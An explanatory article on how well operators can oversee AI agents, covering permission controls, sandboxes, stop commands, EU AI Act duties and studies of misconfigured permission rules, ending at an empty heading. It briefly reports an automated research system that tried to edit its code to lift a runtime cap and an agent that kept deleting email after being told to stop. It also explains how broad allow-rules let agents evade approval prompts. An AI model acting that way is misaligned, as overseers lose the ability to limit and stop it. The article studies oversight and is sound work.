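# Operator competence gaps in the human oversight of AI agents

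## AI agents and the controls their operators hold

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly answers questions, an agent works out the steps towards a goal and carries them out on real files and accounts. Because those steps can go wrong, agents come with controls. A control is any means by which a person can limit, approve, check, stop or reverse what the agent does. The person who sets or uses it is the operator, who is distinct from the deployer, the company that puts the agent into service. Every control requires some skill, and an operator competence gap is the difference between the skill a control requires and the skill its operator has.

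### The agent loop

Suppose the owner of a small shop has a folder of several hundred receipts and asks an agent to tidy it and email a summary to the accountant.

The model only takes in text and produces text, so the ordinary software around it does everything else, including opening folders. That software first assembles a prompt containing the owner's request, some general instructions, a list of the available tools and a note on which folders the agent may write to. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this folder". If the reply is a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Once the prompt includes the file names, the model may request the contents of a few receipts, then a command that sorts them by month, then an email. The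 cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this cycle works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and, increasingly, office work. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle in Claude Code, a rival to Codex. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and that when the accumulated text grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

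Most controls act after the model requests an action and before the software executes it, because the software can still refuse, or wait for a person, before anything happens to the receipts. The agent's closing message ("I sorted your receipts and emailed the summary") only describes its work, which consists of a changed folder and an email in somebody else's inbox.

### What each control does, and what it takes to use it

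Before the run begins, the owner can set permissions, which are standing rules that allow all actions of a given kind, block them, or refer them to the operator. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined the permission controls of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. For the receipts, the owner might allow reading and require approval for deleting and sending. To choose well, the owner has to anticipate which kinds of action the task will involve and which of them could do harm, and has to know what the labels cover. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, which was harmless enough but which the owner could not have predicted from the label. Michael and Roesner attributed this to an automated reviewer, a separate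 AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of a human approver.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that confines what the agent runs to certain folders, or keeps it off the network, whatever commands the model generates. It works even when nobody is paying attention, but the operator has to know what it covers. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox applies only to the built-in tool for running commands; tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. If the shop owner's email connection is such a tool, the sandbox protects the other folders on the computer but doesn't stop the agent from sending a summary to the wrong address.

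The operator also needs to know whether the agent can change a limit set on it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a 2024 test in which the company Sakana AI capped how long an automated research system could run experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the cap.

Some agents show a plan and wait for approval before they start. The plan for the receipts might be to sort by month, remove duplicates, total each month and email the totals. Approving a plan takes more knowledge of the task than of computers. The owner has to notice that "remove duplicates" doesn't define a duplicate, and that two coffees at the same price on the same day are two expenses. The owner should also know that the approved plan is only a forecast. Plans often change during execution, as Passi and Singh point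 out, and Codex gives its model a tool for updating the plan.

While the agent is running, the software can pause it and show a permission prompt, a request that the operator allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. A shop owner might see a line of code that deletes every file whose name ends in "(1)". The owner can answer with one click, but to answer well, they must read the line, work out what it would do in this folder (the files may all be copies, or the scanner may have numbered them that way), and judge whether the task requires it.

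Live monitoring means watching the agent's actions as they happen, usually in a scrolling log or a pane that shows the current plan. The operator needs to know the signs of trouble and spot them as fast as new log entries appear. Passi and Singh complain that builders tend to display whatever the system can easily provide. A log of tool calls is easy to display, but it does little to help a user see that the agent has just accepted a false result from one of those calls.

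Monitoring also requires someone who can watch the agents, which is becoming less safe to assume. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage data by OpenAI and university economists, found that more than 10 percent of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1 percent of daily users at the company regularly start more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, which is more than one person could watch. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) announced agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities", which leave no obvious point at which monitoring would end.

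The stop command ends the agent's run, but the operator has to recognise that something is wrong, know which action actually halts the process, and take it in time. In February 2026, an agent kept deleting a user's email after the user had typed orders to stop. Stopping also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If an agent is stopped after moving half of a user's receipts to another folder, the user has to work out which files were moved.

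Final review comes after the run. In the coding task described in Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, the agent makes the edit, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works", and the user then checks the work by hand. The shop owner would open the folder, add up one month and compare the total with the bank statement. To do this, the owner needs some idea of the right answer that does not come from the agent's summary.

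Tracing how the agent reached its result is harder. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and a user who wanted to audit the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

Undo is the last resort, and it works only for some actions. An operator can restore files if the software kept a record or the owner has a backup, but cannot take back a sent email. Operators therefore have to know whether an action is reversible before they approve it. Permissions can also be hard to revoke. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the access, but an old session reopened from the app's history still had it.

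### The user as overseer

The shop owner became the agent's overseer just by installing it, without the licence or explicit duty that an airline pilot supervising an autopilot has. Usually, the person who wants the work done is also the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes in it.

Makers leave these controls to users because users know what the task was for and the right limits differ from one user to the next. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would frustrate a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it would be too loose for one who never wants the details to leave the computer.

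But the makers rely on the user for much more than preferences. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control", because ChatGPT would request permission before consequential actions and the user could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. In mid-2026 Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in which agent mode works. ChatGPT opened Gmail there without the approval that its ordinary chat mode had required. Users may consider opening their mailbox a consequential action even if OpenAI does not.

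Passi and Singh argue that builders and policymakers tend to treat the user as the safety mechanism while giving that user little of the time, training or authority the job takes. They think this happens because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, and because the market rewards agents that finish the job without interruptions. They fear that users become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they were badly placed to prevent. Their fieldwork comes from a computational biology laboratory, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Still, the people they observed were experts in the tasks they had given the agents and were checking the agents as their research project, whereas a shop owner has to check receipts after closing time.

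### Operators without a software background

Agents that work on a computer's files began as tools for programmers, who could at least be expected to read a command before approving it, but it is no longer safe to assume that their users are programmers. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* now says its coding agent can help with anything a person can do from the command line, including writing documents and searching files. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* reported more than 5 million weekly users. About 20 percent were knowledge workers outside software development, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. About another 5 percent used Codex for personal purposes, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets*. Together, these two groups make up about a quarter of users,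 or well over a million people a week.

Weekly users have since jumped to more than 35 million across Codex and ChatGPT Work, a version of Codex for office workers, according to figures OpenAI gave at the end of September. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported them in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The total is not broken down by occupation. If the June proportion still held, nearly nine million users would be using the agents mainly for something other than software development. The real number is probably higher, because ChatGPT Work is meant for office staff.

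These categories describe what people ask for, which is only a rough guide to what they know. In the study by Johnston and colleagues, an automated classifier labels each request, and each user gets their most frequent label over 30 days. A programmer who mostly has Codex write memos therefore counts as a knowledge worker, while a marketing manager who mostly has it write scripts counts as a developer. The manager is the more worrying case because they are in charge of code they aren't trained to read. Such people are easy to find. OpenAI reported that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the work its own business staff did with Codex.

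Most people who use AI are not yet in this position. Johnston and colleagues found that, as of June, 17.3 percent of active users on organisational accounts and fewer than 1 percent on personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Since August 2025, use by non-developers has grown 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on organisational ones, though from a small base. These newer operators still delegate large tasks. OpenAI estimates that in May 2026 about a quarter of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken a person more than eight hours. A model produced those estimates and OpenAI calls them directional, but if the figure is even roughly right, many people are receiving a day's work at a time, and whoever asked for it has to check it.

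Passi and Singh observe that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. The rules, prompts, log and undo option on the shop owner's screen may likewise offer little protection if the owner cannot use them.

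## What competence to oversee means

A competence gap depends on both the control and its operator, so it shrinks when the operator learns more or the control demands less. In the receipts example, the permission prompt shows a line of code that would delete every file whose name ends in "(1)". A shop owner who cannot read code can only guess whether to approve it. Someone could teach the owner to read such lines, or the agent's maker could change the prompt to show the forty receipts that would be deleted, which any shopkeeper can check.

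Nobody is competent to oversee agents in general. The owner who can't understand the command may be the best person to check the monthly totals, because they know roughly what the shop spends. A programmer could understand the command and have no idea whether the totals are plausible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents, most of them daily, and finds that even these heavy users had difficulty reviewing the code that agents wrote. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) takes from that study the case of an experienced developer who relies too much on an agent when working in a new programming language. The same developer, using the same review screen, now lacks the knowledge that the review requires.

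### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person who has the job of overseeing an agent, and the controls to do it with, provides nominal oversight. The oversight is effective only if that person's use of the controls prevents or corrects the agent's errors. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what has to be true of a person for this to happen. Starting from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

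- Causal power: the overseer can really change what the system does, or what comes of it.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. A person who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that the mind wanders, cannot.
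- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas a university admissions committee may only need to be free to ignore the software's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues also hold that moral responsibility consists of the first three conditions together. If they are right, a user who could not have understood what an agent was doing is not morally responsible for the damage, even if the user approved many prompts.

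Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions for effective oversight. They reason that being competent means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the conditions already cover. They still doubt that anyone without the necessary competence could be effective.

Most of what an operator can learn falls under epistemic access, which requires both information on the screen and the ability to make sense of it. Only the ability is competence. An experienced physician is more likely than a novice to recognise a wrong diagnosis on the same display. Causal power depends mainly on the system, but it also takes some skill, since a stop command is of little use to someone who doesn't know which key halts the process. Self-control depends largely on fatigue and on how the job is organised, though people can learn to recognise when their attention has slipped.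 Intentions have the least to do with competence. Training can teach people what the job requires without making them want to do it, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, notes that designers can influence intentions only indirectly, by making the work more satisfying.

Sterz and colleagues assume that every overseer has some basic knowledge, such as what a stop button is and how to use a computer at the level of an ordinary consumer. This is reasonable for trained staff in a factory or a bank. For people who run agents on their own computers, that knowledge is enough to click "deny" but not to judge when they should.

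### Failures that training would not fix

A failure of oversight comes from a competence gap if a highly skilled person in the operator's place, with everything else unchanged, would have caught the error. If that person would have missed it too, the failure had another cause.

Training operators would not fix oversight failures caused by a lack of authority, information or time, or by pressure to meet a deadline. An office assistant may see that an agent is about to email the wrong client but have no permission to stop it. An operator may have to approve "run script" without seeing the script, which even an expert could not assess. Another may have four seconds for a decision that would take anyone a minute. An operator may also recognise an error but let it pass because the work is due today, as a more skilled colleague with the same deadline might do.

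The shortages are harder to tell apart in practice, because one can feel like another. In an experiment with a simulated drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less connected to the drone's crash, and less knowledgeable, than those who had one. So operators who complain that they don't understand their agent may partly be complaining that they have no power over it.

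The clearest large-scale contrast comes from a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, in which overseers' motives caused much of the harm. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of the proceeds of a loan to return to the lender, which stood in for creditworthiness. The researchers used the results to train "generic" prediction models, whose inputs included gender and nationality, and "fair" models, which left both out.

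They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had recommendations from a fair model, and a third had recommendations from a generic one. The professionals could disregard the advice. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

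The warning did not change how often people followed the advice, and they were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, and the professionals' stated preferences leaned towards applicants from their own country. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

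These overseers had the power to override and had been told about the bias, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for most of what they did. It may explain some of it, since participants also asked for better guidance on when to override. The professionals also earned more when their chosen applicant performed well, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91 or 92 percent against 85 percent), so they could earn more by following discriminatory advice. Sterz and colleagues describe almost the same role conflict in a manager who must both hire the best candidates and prevent unfair hiring. Real employers create that conflict too, so the finding is relevant to practice, but it is weaker evidence about what overseers could achieve if preventing discrimination were their only job.

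### Three hard cases

An expert may see an agent deleting the wrong files and immediately issue the right stop command, yet the deletions continue. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does. The expert has no competence gap in this case, because nobody else would have done better with the same command. The expert would have a gap if they didn't know about another way to halt the agent, such as disconnecting the computer from the network.

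Suppose a complete novice has a perfect interface. Instead of code, the prompt reads, "This will permanently delete 40 receipts. Twelve of them have no other copy." The novice correctly chooses "deny". Under the definition there is no gap, even though this person knows nothing about agents, and that seems right. The decision still requires knowledge of the shop, such as whether the accountant needs those twelve receipts, but the novice has that knowledge. The novice is competent only while the interface is accurate. If the prompt wrongly stated that every receipt had a copy, an expert might discover the mistake by reading the underlying command, but the novice would approve the deletion.

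The definition is hardest to apply to an expert who has two seconds to decide. Read literally, it makes this an enormous competence gap, because the control requires a reading speed that no human has. Yet two seconds is sometimes enough. Sterz and colleagues count it as real oversight when a worker hits the stop button by reflex just before a robot injures somebody. They also accept that a limit of a few seconds can leave an overseer without enough understanding, and that a split-second limit can make it physically impossible to press the button. Skill and time are partly interchangeable. A practised programmer may recognise a dangerous command at a glance when a beginner needs a minute. It seems sensible to speak of a competence gap when practice could bring an operator within the time allowed, and of a lack of time when it could not. An expert who has two seconds to read a page of unfamiliar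 code lacks time, and is no better off than an operator whose stop command does not work.

### Oversight as a chain of probabilities

To correct an agent's error while the agent is running, an operator has to notice that something is happening, understand that it is wrong, choose a control that would help, and use it in time. Each step matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded, so the chance of correcting the error is a product of conditional probabilities:

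P(corrected) = P(notice) × P(understand, given notice) × P(choose the right control, given both) × P(act in time, given all three)

Suppose an operator notices 90 percent of an agent's errors, understands 80 percent of those, picks the right control for 80 percent of the errors understood, and acts in time on 70 percent of those. The operator then corrects about 40 percent of all errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40). The numbers are invented, but they show how someone who is fairly good at every step can still leave three in five errors uncorrected. If a long run contains three errors, and correcting one doesn't affect the chance of correcting the next, the chance of correcting all three is about one in fifteen.

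An operator's overall success rate cannot exceed the success rate at their weakest step. Perfect training in noticing, understanding and choosing would therefore raise this operator's overall rate only to 0.70. Changing the control could do more than training to help the operator act in time at the last step. If the agent waited before each deletion and the operator then acted in time in 95 percent of cases, the overall rate would rise from 0.40 to about 0.55 without any training.

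Because these rates are conditional, a tester has to follow the same errors through all the steps. Suppose half of an agent's errors are so plain that everyone notices and understands them, and the other half are so obscure that nobody notices or understands them. Separate tests of noticing and understanding would each give 0.5, and multiplying the results would give 0.25. The true rate for both steps together is 0.5, because the errors people notice are exactly the ones they understand.

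The chain also assumes that the operator wants to act and that the control works. If the stop command doesn't work, the whole product is zero. The chain counts only missed errors, so an operator who denied every request would get a perfect score while the agent accomplished nothing. A fair test would also record how often the operator blocks actions that were fine. It would have to measure results directly, since perceived oversight (how much control people feel they have) and behavioural oversight (how often they step in) can both differ from effective oversight.

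### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

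Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers can largely decide how to organise this.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these rules. The power to override and stop a system corresponds to causal power and self-control, and the provisions on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. The rules contain little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, which is unfortunate given what the Joint Research Centre found. Neither article specifies how much competence is "necessary" or how anyone should test for it, and Sterz and colleagues expect that the courts will have to decide what effective oversight means.

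As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both duties without changing the wording of either article. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

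Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so they now have to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The stated reason was that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The definition of literacy is also quite general. *AI literacy*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes it as covering the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its risks. An employee could have all of these without being able to read a command that deletes files.

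These rules do little for the shop owner. Sorting receipts is not a high-risk use, so Articles 14 and 26 would not cover it even in 2028, though they probably would apply if the owner used the same agent to rank job applicants. Article 4 concerns staff and others who operate AI on a business's behalf, so it is not much help to an owner who works alone.

### Do such laws assume abilities that people lack?

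*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that laws of this kind rest on an untested assumption that people can do the oversight required of them. Green surveyed 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule that an official can satisfy by rubber-stamping the output. Others left the final decision to human discretion, or called for "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the algorithm, can override it and does not rely on it too much. Most of the evidence Green reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask.

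Police in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. When American judges overrode algorithms, it was often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when the output is wrong. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

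Green also expects this pattern to last, because organisations adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Since judging a prediction is harder than making one, Green doubts that even better training could solve the problem.

Green argues that requiring human oversight can even do harm, by making a bad system look safe and shifting blame to its operators. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had separately admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, Green would instead require it to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval.

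The best reply is that most of this evidence is sound, but it doesn't measure a fixed human ability, because people who fail with one control may succeed with another. Green notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their screening algorithm's errors, and calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. One promising technique is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Sterz and colleagues describe another, in which the system offers a short list that contains the right answer with a known minimum probability. If the list has only one item, the system decides; otherwise a person picks from it. For some tasks, people choose more accurately from such a list than from the full range of options. Sterz and colleagues therefore warn against rejecting human oversight altogether.

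Green's argument about mismatched skills is also weaker for many agent tasks. Much of the evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where nobody knows the right answer when the decision is made. But the shop owner knows the accountant's email address and can spot a wrong one even if the agent is far better at sorting receipts. Other checks are harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a user who approves an agent's actions must judge each one as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the plan and what the agent has already done. They add that current interfaces aren't designed to support this load, and that governance frameworks barely address whether people can handle it.

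The European rules have improved since the Commission's 2021 proposal, one of the drafts that Green examined. The proposal mentioned the overseer's competence only in a non-binding recital, as Sterz and colleagues point out, whereas Article 26 now makes it an obligation. The rubber-stamp loophole is also narrower. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines make clear that adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

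These points are good reasons to keep people in charge of agents, but much weaker reasons to assume that those people are competent to oversee them. Green's demand for evidence therefore remains valid. A company could give its overseers a training course, a stop button and full authority to use it without ever finding out how many errors they catch, and Articles 14 and 26(2) do not expressly require it to find out.

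## Setting permission rules in advance

Long before AI agents existed, researchers tested whether people could set up the security controls on their own computers and accounts. Many participants failed, and some of them believed they had succeeded. Operators of AI agents face much the same task when they write permission rules, such as letting an agent read any file but never send an email.

### Why a rule is harder than a single decision

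Suppose the shop owner's agent asks to delete a file called "March rent (1)". The owner can open the file, see whether it is a copy, and answer. To settle such questions in advance, the owner would have to write a rule about deleting before the agent had proposed anything. Over the next few months the agent might try to delete duplicate receipts, blurred scans, old emails or last year's tax return. "Always allow" would let it delete the tax return, while "Blocked" would stop it from clearing the duplicates, which is part of its job.

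The owner also has to know what the software counts as deleting. If the agent overwrites a spreadsheet with a blank one, the figures are gone, but the software may class that as editing.

The owner may never find out that a rule is too loose, or may learn of it only when the accountant asks for the tax return, because the agent's actions go through without any message. A rule that is too strict is hard to miss because the agent stops or leaves work undone.

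*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) describes similar difficulties for computer security in general. It observes that programmers take writing abstract rules for granted, but many other people may find it alien. Software can do little to check the result, because the right settings depend on what the user really wants, which only the user knows. Some mistakes are permanent, since nobody can be sure that a secret left unprotected for even a short time is still secret. Few people sit down at a computer to manage its security. They want to send an email, and they tend to assume that the protection is working.

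### Tests of email encryption

Whitten and Tygar tested how much this mattered using PGP 5.0, an email encryption program they chose because its interface was good by ordinary standards. PGP gives each user a public key and a linked private key. A sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and the recipient decrypts it with the private key.

The participants were 12 experienced email users, none of whom could say beforehand how public-key encryption differs from other kinds. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five team members, signed and encrypted. Only four managed it, even though a researcher posing as campaign staff emailed hints to participants who made mistakes. Seven started by encrypting the message with their own public key, so the team members couldn't read it. One created new keys on the team members'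 behalf, which didn't work either.

Three participants sent the itinerary unencrypted. Two realised their mistake at once. The third apparently thought PGP had encrypted the message automatically, and in a real campaign would have kept sending secrets unencrypted.

Sixteen years later, the results were no better. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) asked ten pairs of students to exchange encrypted messages using Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. Nine pairs ran out of time. In seven pairs, someone encrypted a message with the sender's own key, the most common mistake in the 1999 study. One student sent a friend their private key and its password, both of which should be kept secret.

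The tenth pair, the only one with a member who had already learned about public-key encryption, succeeded after 45 minutes. This suggests a competence gap. One pair is weak evidence, but the other students' confusion in interviews supports the same explanation.

During the same two weeks, the laboratory also tested tools that required less knowledge. In *We're on the Same Page* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), 25 pairs of novices tried three encryption tools that manage the keys automatically, one of them the researchers' own. They had fifteen minutes with each tool, and the time ran out only once. The novices knew no more about encryption than the Mailvelope users did, but they didn't need to know more to use these tools.

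Automation also created a smaller problem, because some participants distrusted tools that hid the encryption from them. Ruoti and colleagues summarise an earlier replication in which Sheng and colleagues found that a newer version of PGP worked so unobtrusively that users could not tell whether a message they received was encrypted.

Software can't take over permission rules the way it might take over encryption, because the right rules depend on what each user wants. Everyone who encrypts a message to a colleague needs the colleague's key, but two shop owners may want quite different rules for the same folder. Whitten and Tygar argued in 1999 that automation may be able to secure a communications channel but can't determine which files a user wants to share.

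### Settings that people wrongly believe are right

Privacy settings on a social network are closer to an agent's permissions, because the user has to say in advance who may see what. In late 2010, *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network* (Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin) compared the Facebook settings of 65 Columbia University students with what the students wanted.

The students first looked at twelve kinds of information, such as posts about family, religion or alcohol. For each kind, they said whether they wanted to show it to or hide it from friends, friends of friends, members of the university network and strangers, or whether they didn't mind. A program then searched their Facebook activity for keywords and checked who could see the matching posts. Where the settings seemed to contradict a student's wishes, the program displayed the posts and asked the student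 whether this was a real error.

At the start of the study, 95 percent of the students said their settings reflected their attitude to privacy. Yet every student later confirmed at least one error, for a total of 1,191, or about 18 each. Ninety-four percent were showing something they had meant to hide, and 85 percent were hiding something they had meant to show.

Madejski and colleagues put much of the blame on the way Facebook organised its settings by type of data, such as photos, events and status updates. People think about privacy by subject, so a student who wants to stop strangers from seeing stories about drinking cannot easily express this as a rule about photos.

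It is less clear how much the errors mattered. The students said they would take no action on 76 percent of them, so they may have overstated some of their wishes. They were more willing to act when the settings exposed something than when the settings hid it, but they still planned to act on only 30 percent of the errors that exposed something. The count is probably too low, though, because the program ignored photos and grouped similar posts together. The participants were all students at one university who had answered advertisements, and as young, frequent users of Facebook they were probably better at managing their settings than most people.

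A 2011 study by Liu and colleagues, which Madejski and colleagues cite, found a similar problem. The settings on 63 percent of users' photos didn't match the audience the user wanted. In a 2006 survey, 77 percent of Facebook users knew how visible their profiles were, but the survey didn't measure whether the settings matched their wishes, which is what matters for a permission rule.

In *Oops, I Did it Again*, Egelman, Oates and Krishnamurthi (2011) gave Facebook users realistic situations that called for rules the interface could not express. Warning users about a possible error was ineffective on its own, but they made significantly fewer errors when the software also offered them choices.

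### The rules that developers write for coding agents

The permission files of Anthropic's Claude Code suggest that many software developers write rules that grant far more than their wording implies, even though developers should be better at this because writing abstract rules is part of their job.

Claude Code works largely by running commands in a shell, a program (usually Bash) that carries out typed instructions such as "copy this file". An operator who tires of permission prompts can write an allow-rule, which lets every command of a certain form run without a prompt.

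According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had rules for interpreters, such as Bash(python:\*), which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing everything.

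In the rule, "Bash" is the tool, "python" is the word the command must begin with, and the asterisk matches anything after it. When the model requests a command that matches the rule, the software runs it without prompting the operator. The operator may have written the rule with one harmless script in mind, such as one that adds up the columns of a spreadsheet.

Python, however, is an interpreter, a program that carries out any instructions written in the Python language, and the agent writes those instructions. They can add up columns, but they can also delete a folder, upload its contents to a website, or start another program, including the shell. The command begins with "python" in every case, so the rule allows all of these actions. A second rule that requires approval for "rm", the usual command for deleting files, doesn't help much, because a Python script can delete files without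 it. The only remaining limits are those outside the rules, such as a sandbox or the restrictions on the operator's own user account.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 43 percent is a share of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If it is a share of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. If it is a share of rule-writers, about 21 percent of all users had an interpreter rule. Either way, many people had one. Anthropic also had a reason to publish these figures, since it was arguing that an automated reviewer should replace manual approval as the default. The figures are still the best available, because only Anthropic can see how its users as a whole have set up their agents.

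Outsiders can see only the files that developers make public. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files from GitHub, a website where developers share code, and counted what they allowed:

| Command allowed with any continuation | What it normally does | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| find | searches for files | 29.0% |
| rm | deletes files | 22.2% |
| curl | transfers data to and from the web | 21.3% |
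| git push | sends code to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| python | runs Python instructions | 14.5% |
| node | runs JavaScript instructions | 14.4% |
| bash | opens a new shell | 2.6% |

Only 1.1 percent of the files contained any rule that blocked something.

A rule that lets an agent run "find" without asking can also let it delete files, because the command's "-exec" option runs another command on whatever it finds. An operator might reasonably allow "find" in the belief that it only searches, whereas anyone who allows "rm" knows that the rule is about deleting. UpGuard thinks many users allowed utilities like "find" without realising that they could be used to delete files.

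UpGuard sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results, and its sample is self-selected. Developers normally keep these files out of shared code, and those who published them may have been less careful than others or working on hobby projects where little was at stake. UpGuard also treats each file as one user, although a developer may have several projects, each with its own file. This may partly explain why its figures for interpreters are lower than Anthropic's. A developer with a Python rule in only one of ten projects would count as a user with such a rule in Anthropic's figures, but the other nine files would lower UpGuard's percentage. Some of the difference may also be due to growth between January and June.

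Neither set of figures measures what the operators understood. Some developers surely know what a Python rule allows and accept the risk because prompts slow them down. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks, which is hard to do by misunderstanding a rule. UpGuard concludes that a significant proportion of developers put convenience ahead of security, which would be a matter of motive rather than competence.

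The agent also helps write the rules. When an operator repeatedly approves similar commands, Claude Code offers to add a rule allowing them in future. UpGuard points out that such a rule must be broad enough to cover the next, slightly different command, so the agent may propose allowing a program to run with any arguments. The operator, in the middle of other work, then has to judge quickly how much a rule they did not write would allow. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

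A rule stays in the file until somebody removes it. Operators are seldom prompted to remove a rule that is too broad, because it causes no interruptions. Researchers designing new permission systems have given this little attention. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly allowed users to change or withdraw a permission later.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used the automated reviewer by default. While it is on, the software ignores allow-rules as broad as the Python one but keeps them in the settings file. They apply again as soon as the operator switches to another mode, so an operator can't tell from the file alone which rules are in force.

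### An experiment with rules in plain language

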